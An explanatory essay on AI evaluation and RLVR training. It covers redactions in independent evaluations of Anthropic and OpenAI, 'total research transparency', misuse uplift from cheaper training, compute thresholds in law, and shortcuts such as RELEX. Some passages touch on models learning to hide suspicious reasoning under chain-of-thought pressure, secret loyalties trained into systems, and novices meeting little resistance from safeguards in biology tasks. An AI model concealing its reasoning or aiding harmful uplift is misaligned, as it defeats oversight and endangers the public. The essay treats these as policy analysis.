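Anthropic's Dario Amodei said publicly in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work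 and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time.

According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some laboratories, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

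These terms differ in what they allow a company to hide. A company that approves whole reports can block an unwelcome conclusion. One that can only remove secrets must leave the conclusion in, but can still remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader. The right to disclose large cuts helps because readers can then learn that the published evidence is incomplete.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for work. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, and Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to accept more redactions.

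Employees who talk to evaluators may face risks too. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). All three disputed this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, considered communicating with the evaluator METR part of the job, but reported being told that the manner of doing so was the problem.

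### When trade secrets are the evidence

The central difficulty with this approach is that trade secrets and evidence of risk overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. If a document contains both the evidence and the method, publishing the evidence also reveals the method.

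METR faced this problem in November 2026, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

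Anthropic's explanation fits both motives for secrecy, because information that would help other developers move faster could bring dangerous systems closer and would also help Anthropic's competitors. The redactions are a particular problem because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers benefit most from examining evidence themselves when it is ambiguous, but here they had to rely on METR's reading.

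METR's access told the public something it would not otherwise have known. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could learn about this disagreement without seeing any training secrets.

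Evidence and method overlap especially heavily in RLVR, because the reward is part of the method and also evidence about what the model has learned to do. Many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. If training punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it rather than stop acting on it. Several companies have nevertheless reported training on the chain of thought by accident. To check whether this has happened again, an outsider needs to know which parts of the output the reward scored. A summary from the company would not reveal an accident that the company had missed, but the training code might.

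An evaluator with full access could inspect that code and publish a short finding, such as "the reward did not score the chain of thought". This would give nothing useful to a competitor. The approach works fairly well for simple yes-or-no questions, but less well when the judgement depends on many private details, as in METR's assessment of research speed, or when the evaluator does not know what to look for.

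### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposes the opposite remedy. In its Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI development, and the companies involved would open their research to everyone, which the group calls "total research transparency". Anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The weights would remain secret, even from the researchers, as would customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

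The data centres used for research would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second, partly to stop anyone from stealing the weights. At that rate, someone could still copy out a terabyte of weights in less than 12 days, so the limit would not be enough by itself. The plan also calls for publishing a copy of everything sent out, which would give outsiders a chance to notice a theft.

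The plan appeals to Cotra because outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered. They could discuss what they found with anyone from the first day, and researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could point out when a company broke a rule. A company would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a system on which governments or armed forces relied. Under this plan, everyone would receive the invented RLVR paper's fivefold saving and its diagnostic together, and could test both on the most capable models.

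The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the race between companies, since a company gains less from a better algorithm if its rivals can copy it immediately, but covert projects could copy it too. The group notes that a new optimisation algorithm spreads easily, whereas a huge library of reinforcement learning tasks does not, and it wants regulators to steer companies towards progress that is harder to copy. An RLVR shortcut that fits in a formula is easy to copy, so it is the kind of discovery the group would rather companies did not make.

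Restricting methods might not do much to contain them. The group, whose members say they are not security experts, very roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure site and auditors published redacted reports, about 47% would still leak, mainly because researchers would remember what they had learned when they went home. Keeping them on site would reduce the figure to about 14%. These guesses suggest that removing methods from reports does little unless a company can also control what its staff take with them.

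In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A shares its enthusiasm for open and reproducible AI science and would like safety advocates to stop arguing for secrecy. The critic is less sure how the plan would put transparency into practice, and objects that it has no real procedure for deciding what to do with the information. Seeing a dangerous training run does not help much if the two governments cannot agree whether to stop it.

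Plan A also combines open methods with government oversight of large computing facilities. Without that oversight, its transparency would simply mean publishing the leading companies' best methods. Even with oversight, a training run as small as the one for the smallest *Tulu 3* model could probably go unnoticed, and a published shortcut would make such runs smaller still. Securing the weights of the most advanced models would not stop someone from applying the shortcut to an older model that anyone can already download.

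Cotra concedes that total research transparency would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The US advantage in computing power would probably shrink too, because Plan A also limits competition in that area. She thinks countries will most likely have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, which METR is trying to develop. She is optimistic about what embedded assessments can achieve, but thinks anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful AI systems.

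## How much cheaper training adds to the ability to do harm

Cheaper RLVR helps someone do harm only if the price of training was holding them back, and often it isn't. Some published training runs already cost as little as $9, and in one study, novices did much better on biology tasks by using commercial chatbots, without training anything. Savings matter most to a group that has a suitable model, a way to check its answers and the necessary skill, but can afford only a few training runs.

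### From a published method to a harmful act

A person who wants to use a published method to cause harm first needs a base model. They can use an open-weight one, but what it already knows will limit the result, because RLVR rewards correct answers without teaching the subject. A model that knows almost no chemistry will rarely produce a correct answer to reward.

The person also needs a verifier for the harmful task. Verifiers are easier to build for software, where a program can often check whether another program worked as intended. In biology the real test is usually a laboratory experiment, which takes too long and costs too much to repeat for millions of rollouts. A developer could reward answers to written questions instead, but the resulting model might answer well and still give advice that fails in the laboratory. Most efficiency methods do not remove this obstacle, because they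 require an existing verifier.

Training also requires tasks of the right difficulty, and choosing them takes some understanding of the subject. Methods that need less data make this easier. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on 50 mathematics problems with models that other teams had trained on about 8,000 and 57,000. One expert could write 50 problems in a few days, but not 57,000. Reducing the data needed might therefore matter more for misuse than reducing the computation, although the paper tests only mathematics.

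Running the training also takes skill, as Verma's near-mistake with a healthy run shows. Working code, such as the program Fayyazi and colleagues released, reduces the skill required.

Most efficiency methods directly lower only one obstacle to causing harm, the computation needed to train a model. A person with a trained model still has to carry out the harmful act, which may require materials, equipment, access to a target and a way to avoid detection. A cyberattack usually requires fewer of these than a biological attack, so a better model helps a cyberattacker more.

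The saving has to be weighed against these other obstacles. If a run became free and the other obstacles stayed the same, a group that already had a 90% chance of finding the money would become at most a ninth more likely to cause harm. A group that had only a 10% chance of finding it could become ten times as likely to cause harm. Ten times a very small chance may still be small, but we can't assume the method makes no difference.

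### What a fivefold saving changes

A simple formula gives the approximate cost of a training run:

cost = steps × rollouts per step × tokens per rollout × price per token

The price per token includes both generating the token and training on it. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts per step and 4,000 tokens per rollout would generate about 2 billion tokens and cost $10,240 at $5 per million tokens. A method that cuts any one of these four factors to a fifth, with the others unchanged, would cut the cost to $2,048. The table shows how many complete runs different budgets would buy.

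| Budget | Runs at $10,240 | Runs at $2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| $50,000 | 4 | 24 |
| $1 million | 97 | 488 |

Only the group with $5,000 can do something it could not do before. The two richer groups can run more experiments or train a larger model for the same money. The compute needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a fivefold saving would pay for a model about five times as large.

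Total savings are often smaller than the reported speedup suggests because a method may speed up only part of the training run. In the 198-hour run described by Wu and colleagues, the model spent 154 hours generating answers. Making generation five times faster would cut that to 31 hours, but the other 44 hours of work would remain. The whole run would take 75 hours, making it 2.6 times faster.

Cheaper training doesn't lower wages either. If a group spends $60,000 on staff and needs one run, the fivefold saving cuts its total cost by about 12%, from $70,240 to $62,048. If it needs ten runs to get the training to work, the total falls by about half, from $162,400 to $80,480. Cheaper training therefore helps most with trial and error, and a group attempting an unfamiliar task would need more of that than one following a tested recipe.

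### What published training runs cost

The *Tina* experiments show that a whole project can cost far more than a single success. Wang and colleagues rented two graphics processors at about $1 an hour each. They put the cost of reproducing their best checkpoint at $9, including $1 for testing it, and the cost of reproducing every experiment in the paper at $526.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, gives higher prices for larger models. It estimates that using the ReTool method to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to use a code interpreter while it reasons cost about $10,000. The team's own method, Training-Free GRPO, does not change a model's weights. Instead, the model answers each question several times, compares its successes with its failures and writes short lessons, which the software adds to later prompts.

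Akgül and colleagues also avoid reinforcement learning. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, generates one set of answers in advance and trains a small add-on to the model, concentrating on the tokens where the model was most uncertain. They compare it with SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two public projects that used full reinforcement learning.

| Method | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina | 1.5 billion parameters | $9 for the best checkpoint | 43.3% on AIME-24, up from 23.3% |
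| ReTool | 32 billion, with a code interpreter | About $10,000 | 67.0% on AIME-24, against 29.6% without this training |
| Training-Free GRPO | 671 billion, with a code interpreter | About $18 | 82.7% on AIME-24, up from 80.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 32 billion | $5,737 | 40.9% average on six mathematics tests, up from 35.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 32 billion | About $103,000 | 43.6% on the same tests, up from 35.3% |
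| ReasonMaxxer | 32 billion | $25 | 44.0% on the same tests, up from 35.3% |

None of these prices includes the base model, which accounts for much of the final ability. Training-Free GRPO has the highest score in the table for $18, but its 671-billion-parameter model already scored 80.0% without the method. Someone with a weak model would not get a strong one by spending $18 this way. In the Tencent team's tests, a 72-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 13.5% to 14.9%, and a 32-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy on a web-searching task fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.5%.

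Tina also started from a model that had been trained to imitate a much stronger reasoning model. Its 43.3% on AIME-24 means it solved 13 of 30 problems, with one attempt at each, so a few lucky answers could change the score substantially. The starting model scored only 31.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Five models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored between 31.8% and 35.4%, so they remained almost as weak in science.

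The ReasonMaxxer comparison needs more caution. The Open-Reasoner-Zero figure is an estimate, because that project did not publish its training time and Akgül and colleagues inferred it from the project's code. Their test scores also differ sharply from other people's. They measured the model that Tina started from at 43.6% on MATH-500, while Wang and colleagues measured it at 82.6%. ReasonMaxxer raised the score from 43.6% to 66.2%, which is still below what Wang and colleagues obtained with no further training. Akgül and colleagues asked this model for concise solutions, which may have suppressed the long reasoning it had learned to write, so some of the apparent gain could come from undoing the effect of the prompt. The results for ordinary base models do not have this problem, and there ReasonMaxxer cost a few dollars and performed about as well as full reinforcement learning.

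All the models in the table were trained on mathematics. Their training costs show that a small group can afford RLVR or something similar, but they don't show how much a dangerous ability would cost.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that greater efficiency has at the same time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it, including poorer developers. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can get a better model for the same amount of money.

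The money a developer invests buys a certain number of calculations, depending on the price of hardware, and the algorithm turns those calculations into performance. Cheaper chips provide more calculations per dollar, and methods such as GRPO get more performance from the same number of calculations. Both hardware and algorithms have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms alone halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

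If everyone has the same methods, the developers who spend the most stay ahead, even as others reach the capabilities those developers had earlier. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest developers' models and spread to others later. This delay gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by using the stronger models to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. Publishing an efficiency method could shorten the delay, but it would also give the largest developers better models for defending people, at least against cyberattacks.

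The model is less reassuring when performance has a ceiling. If an attack needs a certain level of ability and gains nothing from a better AI model, the leaders' advantage is of no use in that attack. The access effect then dominates, because all that matters is how many people can reach the required level. Pilz and colleagues also note that the largest developers can widen their lead with private methods, and that releasing a model's weights lets other people use it without paying to train it.

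### Rules that depend on training computation

Several laws identify the most capable models by the number of calculations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act also used 10²⁶ when the governor signed it in December 2025 (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

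Ordinary RLVR runs were never close to these figures. The early DeepSeek run generated about 5.3 million answers. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, and each token required about eight operations for each of the 37 billion parameters the model uses at a time, the run took roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 1/800 of the EU figure. The European Commission's guidelines treat a group that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so a group that did a run like this on a large public model would not count as its provider.

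More efficient reinforcement learning weakens the rules mainly for companies near the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶. Cutting the reinforcement learning compute to a fifth would bring the total to 9 × 10²⁵, and California's threshold would no longer cover the model, even though it is equally capable. If reinforcement learning made up only a tenth of the original total, the same cut would leave the total at about 1.2 × 10²⁶, still above the threshold.

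This is already a practical problem. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than just more computation. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

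Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and favour better-funded ones. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's disclosure four days later suggests that Sacks overstates the computation a leading model needs.

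Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two and a half years of progress. Regulators would then have to lower it again, and each reduction would cover more small developers. A threshold based on spending on computation has the same weakness. One based on a company's revenue avoids this problem, but it can miss a small company with a dangerous model.

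Measuring ability directly would avoid the problem if the measurement were reliable. One proposal uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based only on it would miss everything that a better RLVR method adds. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

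The forum post's main concern is international agreements such as Plan A, which rely on monitoring large computing facilities. If developers can train leading models with much less computation than the plan assumes, unmonitored facilities could become dangerous sooner.

### Whether RLVR creates abilities or brings them out

A method that only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable adds less than one that teaches it something new. Researchers usually investigate the difference by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the proportion of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is:

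pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on its first attempt but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Someone who looked only at first attempts would conclude that the model couldn't solve it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base model was not just guessing, since it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school mathematics problems that it solved.

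Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but reduced the range of problems they could solve. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new reasoning patterns.

Akgül and colleagues looked for the same effect in individual tokens. At each point in the base model's answers, they compared its top token with that of its trained version. The two differed at only about 1–4% of positions, and the trained model's token was nearly always among the base model's top five. Substituting the trained model's token at those positions made the base model exactly as accurate as the trained one. The small number of disagreements is more informative than this match, because replacing nearly every token on which two models disagree simply reproduces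 the trained model's answer.

Later replies challenge what pass@k can show. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that base models reach some correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that RLVR makes this less common by encouraging correct reasoning. Tu and colleagues note that gains from RLVR often look larger when a test requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. They also cite work in which longer training, with periodic resets and limits on how far the model could drift, produced solutions that the researchers could not obtain by sampling the base model.

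*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) offers an explanation for the decline in pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. Chen and colleagues found that training enabled a model with 7 billion parameters to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but left it unable to solve a larger number that it had solved before. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

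Not all of those successes are proof of new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so some problems that seemed unsolvable were probably solvable with more attempts. Stronger evidence of new abilities comes from training only on problems that the model had not solved in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

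In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger improvement across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. However, before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave each model a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 hard problems. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that new abilities can come from a stronger model, though the method used very few examples.

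Other researchers have looked for new abilities without relying on pass@k. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a Princeton group trained models on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve longer puzzles and combine operations in arrangements they had not seen in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were almost absent early in training and clearly present at the end. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These findings can all be true because they concern different tasks and different parts of the model.

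The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much the base model's limits matter depends on the model, the task and the length of training. Short, ordinary runs on small models mostly bring out existing abilities, but longer runs, or runs with help from a stronger model, can sometimes add new ones.

This lowers the estimate of what a cheap method adds, but not to zero. An attacker with a reliable verifier could often skip the training, let the base model try many times and keep the attempt that worked, but an attacker who gets only one chance needs the model to be right the first time. Reliability also matters for long tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the steps are independent, a model that completes each step 60% of the time will finish the task 0.6% of the time. Raising the rate to 90% per step raises that to 35%,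 even if the model hasn't learned to do any new step.

### Measured uplift

The most direct measurements of uplift compare people who have a model with people who do not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and most completed one computing task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

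Access to models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts who had only the internet and much less time scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one long virology task, they did no better than novices without models, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper.

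The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of the participants with models reported no difficulty with the safeguards. These participants used commercial models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did no training. A cheaper training method would therefore have to add to the considerable help novices can already get.

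The study could overstate or understate the risk. All the tasks were digital, so it does not show whether the participants could have done the work in a laboratory. Some had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack. But models have improved since the study, and people may have become better at using them. Zhang and colleagues published overall results without operational details, and argued that hiding the evidence would make it harder to prepare defences.

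Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous further training could make them by training versions to perform as well as possible on risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but OpenAI did not think it substantially advanced the frontier.

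That test was reassuring about gpt-oss at the time, since OpenAI had far more skill and computing power than most attackers. It is much less reassuring about the stronger open-weight models released since. It also measured the combined effect of a base model, a training method, specialised tasks and an expert team, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### The uplift from a single method

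No published study has measured how much a single efficiency method adds to anyone's ability to do harm. To measure this, researchers would need to give similar teams the same base model, tasks and budget, but give the new method to only some of them. All the teams would need the methods that are already public, since a real attacker would have those too. The researchers would then compare what people could do with the resulting models. Training on harmful tasks could create a dangerous model, so the researchers would probably have to use harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

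Researchers can make a rough upper estimate without that experiment by looking at how much extra computing helps with existing methods. If a new method produces the same final model at a fifth of the computing cost, it can help a team no more than a computing budget five times as large. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised first-attempt accuracy on two difficult mathematics tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%. A method that made 20 passes affordable would therefore have added almost nothing for a team that could already afford five. It would have added much more for a team that could not, and might have done so for one that spent the savings on a larger model or more varied tasks.

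## Whether research on training dynamics can be separated from faster training

The proposal to publish evidence but restrict methods assumes that researchers can describe how training unfolds without showing others how to speed it up. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is sometimes impossible. Three papers reported that weights follow a simple path during RLVR, and each also used this finding to skip much of the training. Studies of unreliable reasoning and reward hacking are easier to separate from faster training, although some of them improve training too.

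### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

For *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues collected checkpoints from 12 RLVR runs on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fitted a straight line to the path of each weight. They measured the fit with R², the share of a quantity's variation that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line ÷ sum of squared distances from the average)

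An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and 0 means that the line fits the points no better than their average does. Suppose a weight is 1, 3, 2 and 4 thousandths above its starting value at four evenly spaced checkpoints. The average is 2.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 5. The best line passes through 1.3, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7, and the squared distances from it add up to 1.8. R² is therefore 1 − 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.64, even though the weight fell between the second and third checkpoints.

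In the 12 runs, the median R² for weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, and 70–82% of the weights scored above 0.7. The model's outputs behaved in much the same way. Wang and colleagues recalculated the probability of each token in a fixed set of answers at every checkpoint. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while the probabilities of most tokens in arithmetic steps hardly changed.

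The thirteenth setting was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. Its median R² was only 0.43, and about a quarter of its weights scored above 0.7. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR matters more than the 0.7 cut-off, because each checkpoint starts where the last one ended, so even a weight that drifts at random usually scores above zero. But the comparison is imperfect, because the results table lists a different starting model for the supervised run and a learning rate (the size of each update) 1,000 times as high as in most of the RLVR runs.

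The earliest of the three papers provides better-matched evidence because it tested different training methods on the same models. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also found nearly linear movement under reinforcement learning, but not under supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

### Why noisy rewards might produce a straight path

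Wang and colleagues first ruled out three simpler explanations for the linear pattern. Weights that changed by more than 5% still averaged above 0.7, so the pattern wasn't just a result of weights barely moving. A cruder optimiser gave the same result, so the pattern didn't come from the optimiser (the program that turns each calculated change into an update) smoothing the path. The pattern also didn't depend on supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, since it appeared in a run that started directly from a base model.

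Their own explanation is that the reward is noisy. RLVR usually gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalises sound steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. These errors differ from answer to answer and largely cancel out over many training steps, leaving a push towards the patterns that appear most often in correct answers. This push keeps roughly the same direction throughout the run.

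They support this with a mathematical argument about a simplified form of GRPO. If the weights stay close to their starting values, each update is approximately:

update ≈ √(p ÷ (1 − p)) × fixed direction

Here p is the model's success rate, and the fixed direction is the average change that would make the starting model's correct answers more likely. As p rises from 20% to 80%, the multiplier grows only from 0.5 to 2, so the pace changes moderately and the direction barely changes. The assumption may fail in a very long training run. If the developers change the mix of questions during training, Wang and colleagues expect several straight segments instead of one line.

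The most direct test would be to reduce the noise in the RLVR reward and see whether the path becomes less straight, but that would have required far too many extra rollouts. The team instead added noise to supervised fine-tuning by reversing the training signal for randomly chosen tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more noise. Noise therefore seems to contribute to the straight path, but it may not be the whole explanation, because R² stayed below the levels seen in RLVR.

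### The speed-up in the same paper

If the weights move in a straight line, a trainer can extend the line instead of running more steps. Wang and colleagues alternated ordinary training with jumps along the line. In one schedule, they trained for 20 steps, measured how the weights had moved, and then moved them as far as another 100 steps would have at that rate. The model reached 38% on AIME-24, a competition mathematics test, after 180 real steps. Ordinary training needed 1,100 steps to reach the same score, so the reported speed-up was 6.1-fold.

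The speedup was smaller at higher accuracy. To reach 40%, the best schedule needed 900 real steps and was only 1.6 times faster than ordinary training. Both figures come from a single series of runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the linear pattern also appeared in much larger models.

Simply taking larger steps does not work. When the team raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on the same test fell from 42% to 32%. A single update is almost all noise and points only slightly in the main direction, so enlarging it mostly enlarges the noise. The shortcut works because it first averages the noise over many steps. A trainer therefore needs to know that the long-run path is straight, which researchers learned by studying training dynamics.

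### AlphaRL and RELEX

Cai and Cao's team had already turned the same regularity into a shortcut called AlphaRL. They took the change in each table of weights over training and split it into simple patterns ordered by strength, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The strongest pattern from each table, scaled up to the size of the full change, recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average.

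AlphaRL predicts how that strongest pattern will develop. With 40% of the training steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.3% on six tests, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model. With two other training algorithms, it scored about two points below the fully trained models. With 10% of the steps, it fell well short in all three cases. The paper suggests the same pattern could also help people monitor training.

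RELEX, which Wei and colleagues published in May 2026, looks for one direction that holds throughout the observed part of the run. AlphaRL analyses each checkpoint separately, so its main pattern can change from one checkpoint to the next. RELEX works as follows for each table of weights in the model:

1. Run ordinary RLVR for a short time, and save the weights at every step.
2. Subtract the starting weights from each checkpoint, write each set of changes as one long row, and stack the rows.
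3. Use singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best captures the movement in all the rows.
4. Calculate how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction. This distance is its coefficient.
5. Fit a straight line to the coefficients, and read off the value at a later step.
6. Multiply the direction by that value, and add the result to the starting weights.

A hypothetical table has two weights and three saved checkpoints. The changes are in thousandths, and the main direction is 0.6 for the first weight and 0.8 for the second.

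| Step | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 500 (predicted) | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The coefficient grows by 0.02 per step, so the line gives 0.02 × 500 = 10 at step 500. Multiplying the direction by 10 gives the predicted changes of 6 and 8 thousandths, without any training after step 75.

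Extending a line this far also magnifies small errors. If the coefficient at step 75 were 1.6 instead of 1.5, the fitted line would give about 10.9 at step 500, so an error of 0.1 would grow to 0.9. Finding the main direction first helps by removing much of the noise. Most of the coefficients that Wei and colleagues measured had an R² above 0.98, a much closer fit than Wang and colleagues found for individual weights.

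Wei and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on the MATH dataset and compared them with models predicted from the first 15–20% of each run. The table shows scores on the MATH test.

| Model | Before training (%) | Full RLVR (%) | RELEX (%) | AlphaRL at the same cost (%) | Share of training used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 80.7 | 15% |
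| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 20% |

The models also improved on five competition tests that were not part of the training. Across all six tests, RELEX's average score was slightly higher than full RLVR's on the two smaller models and about one point lower on the largest.

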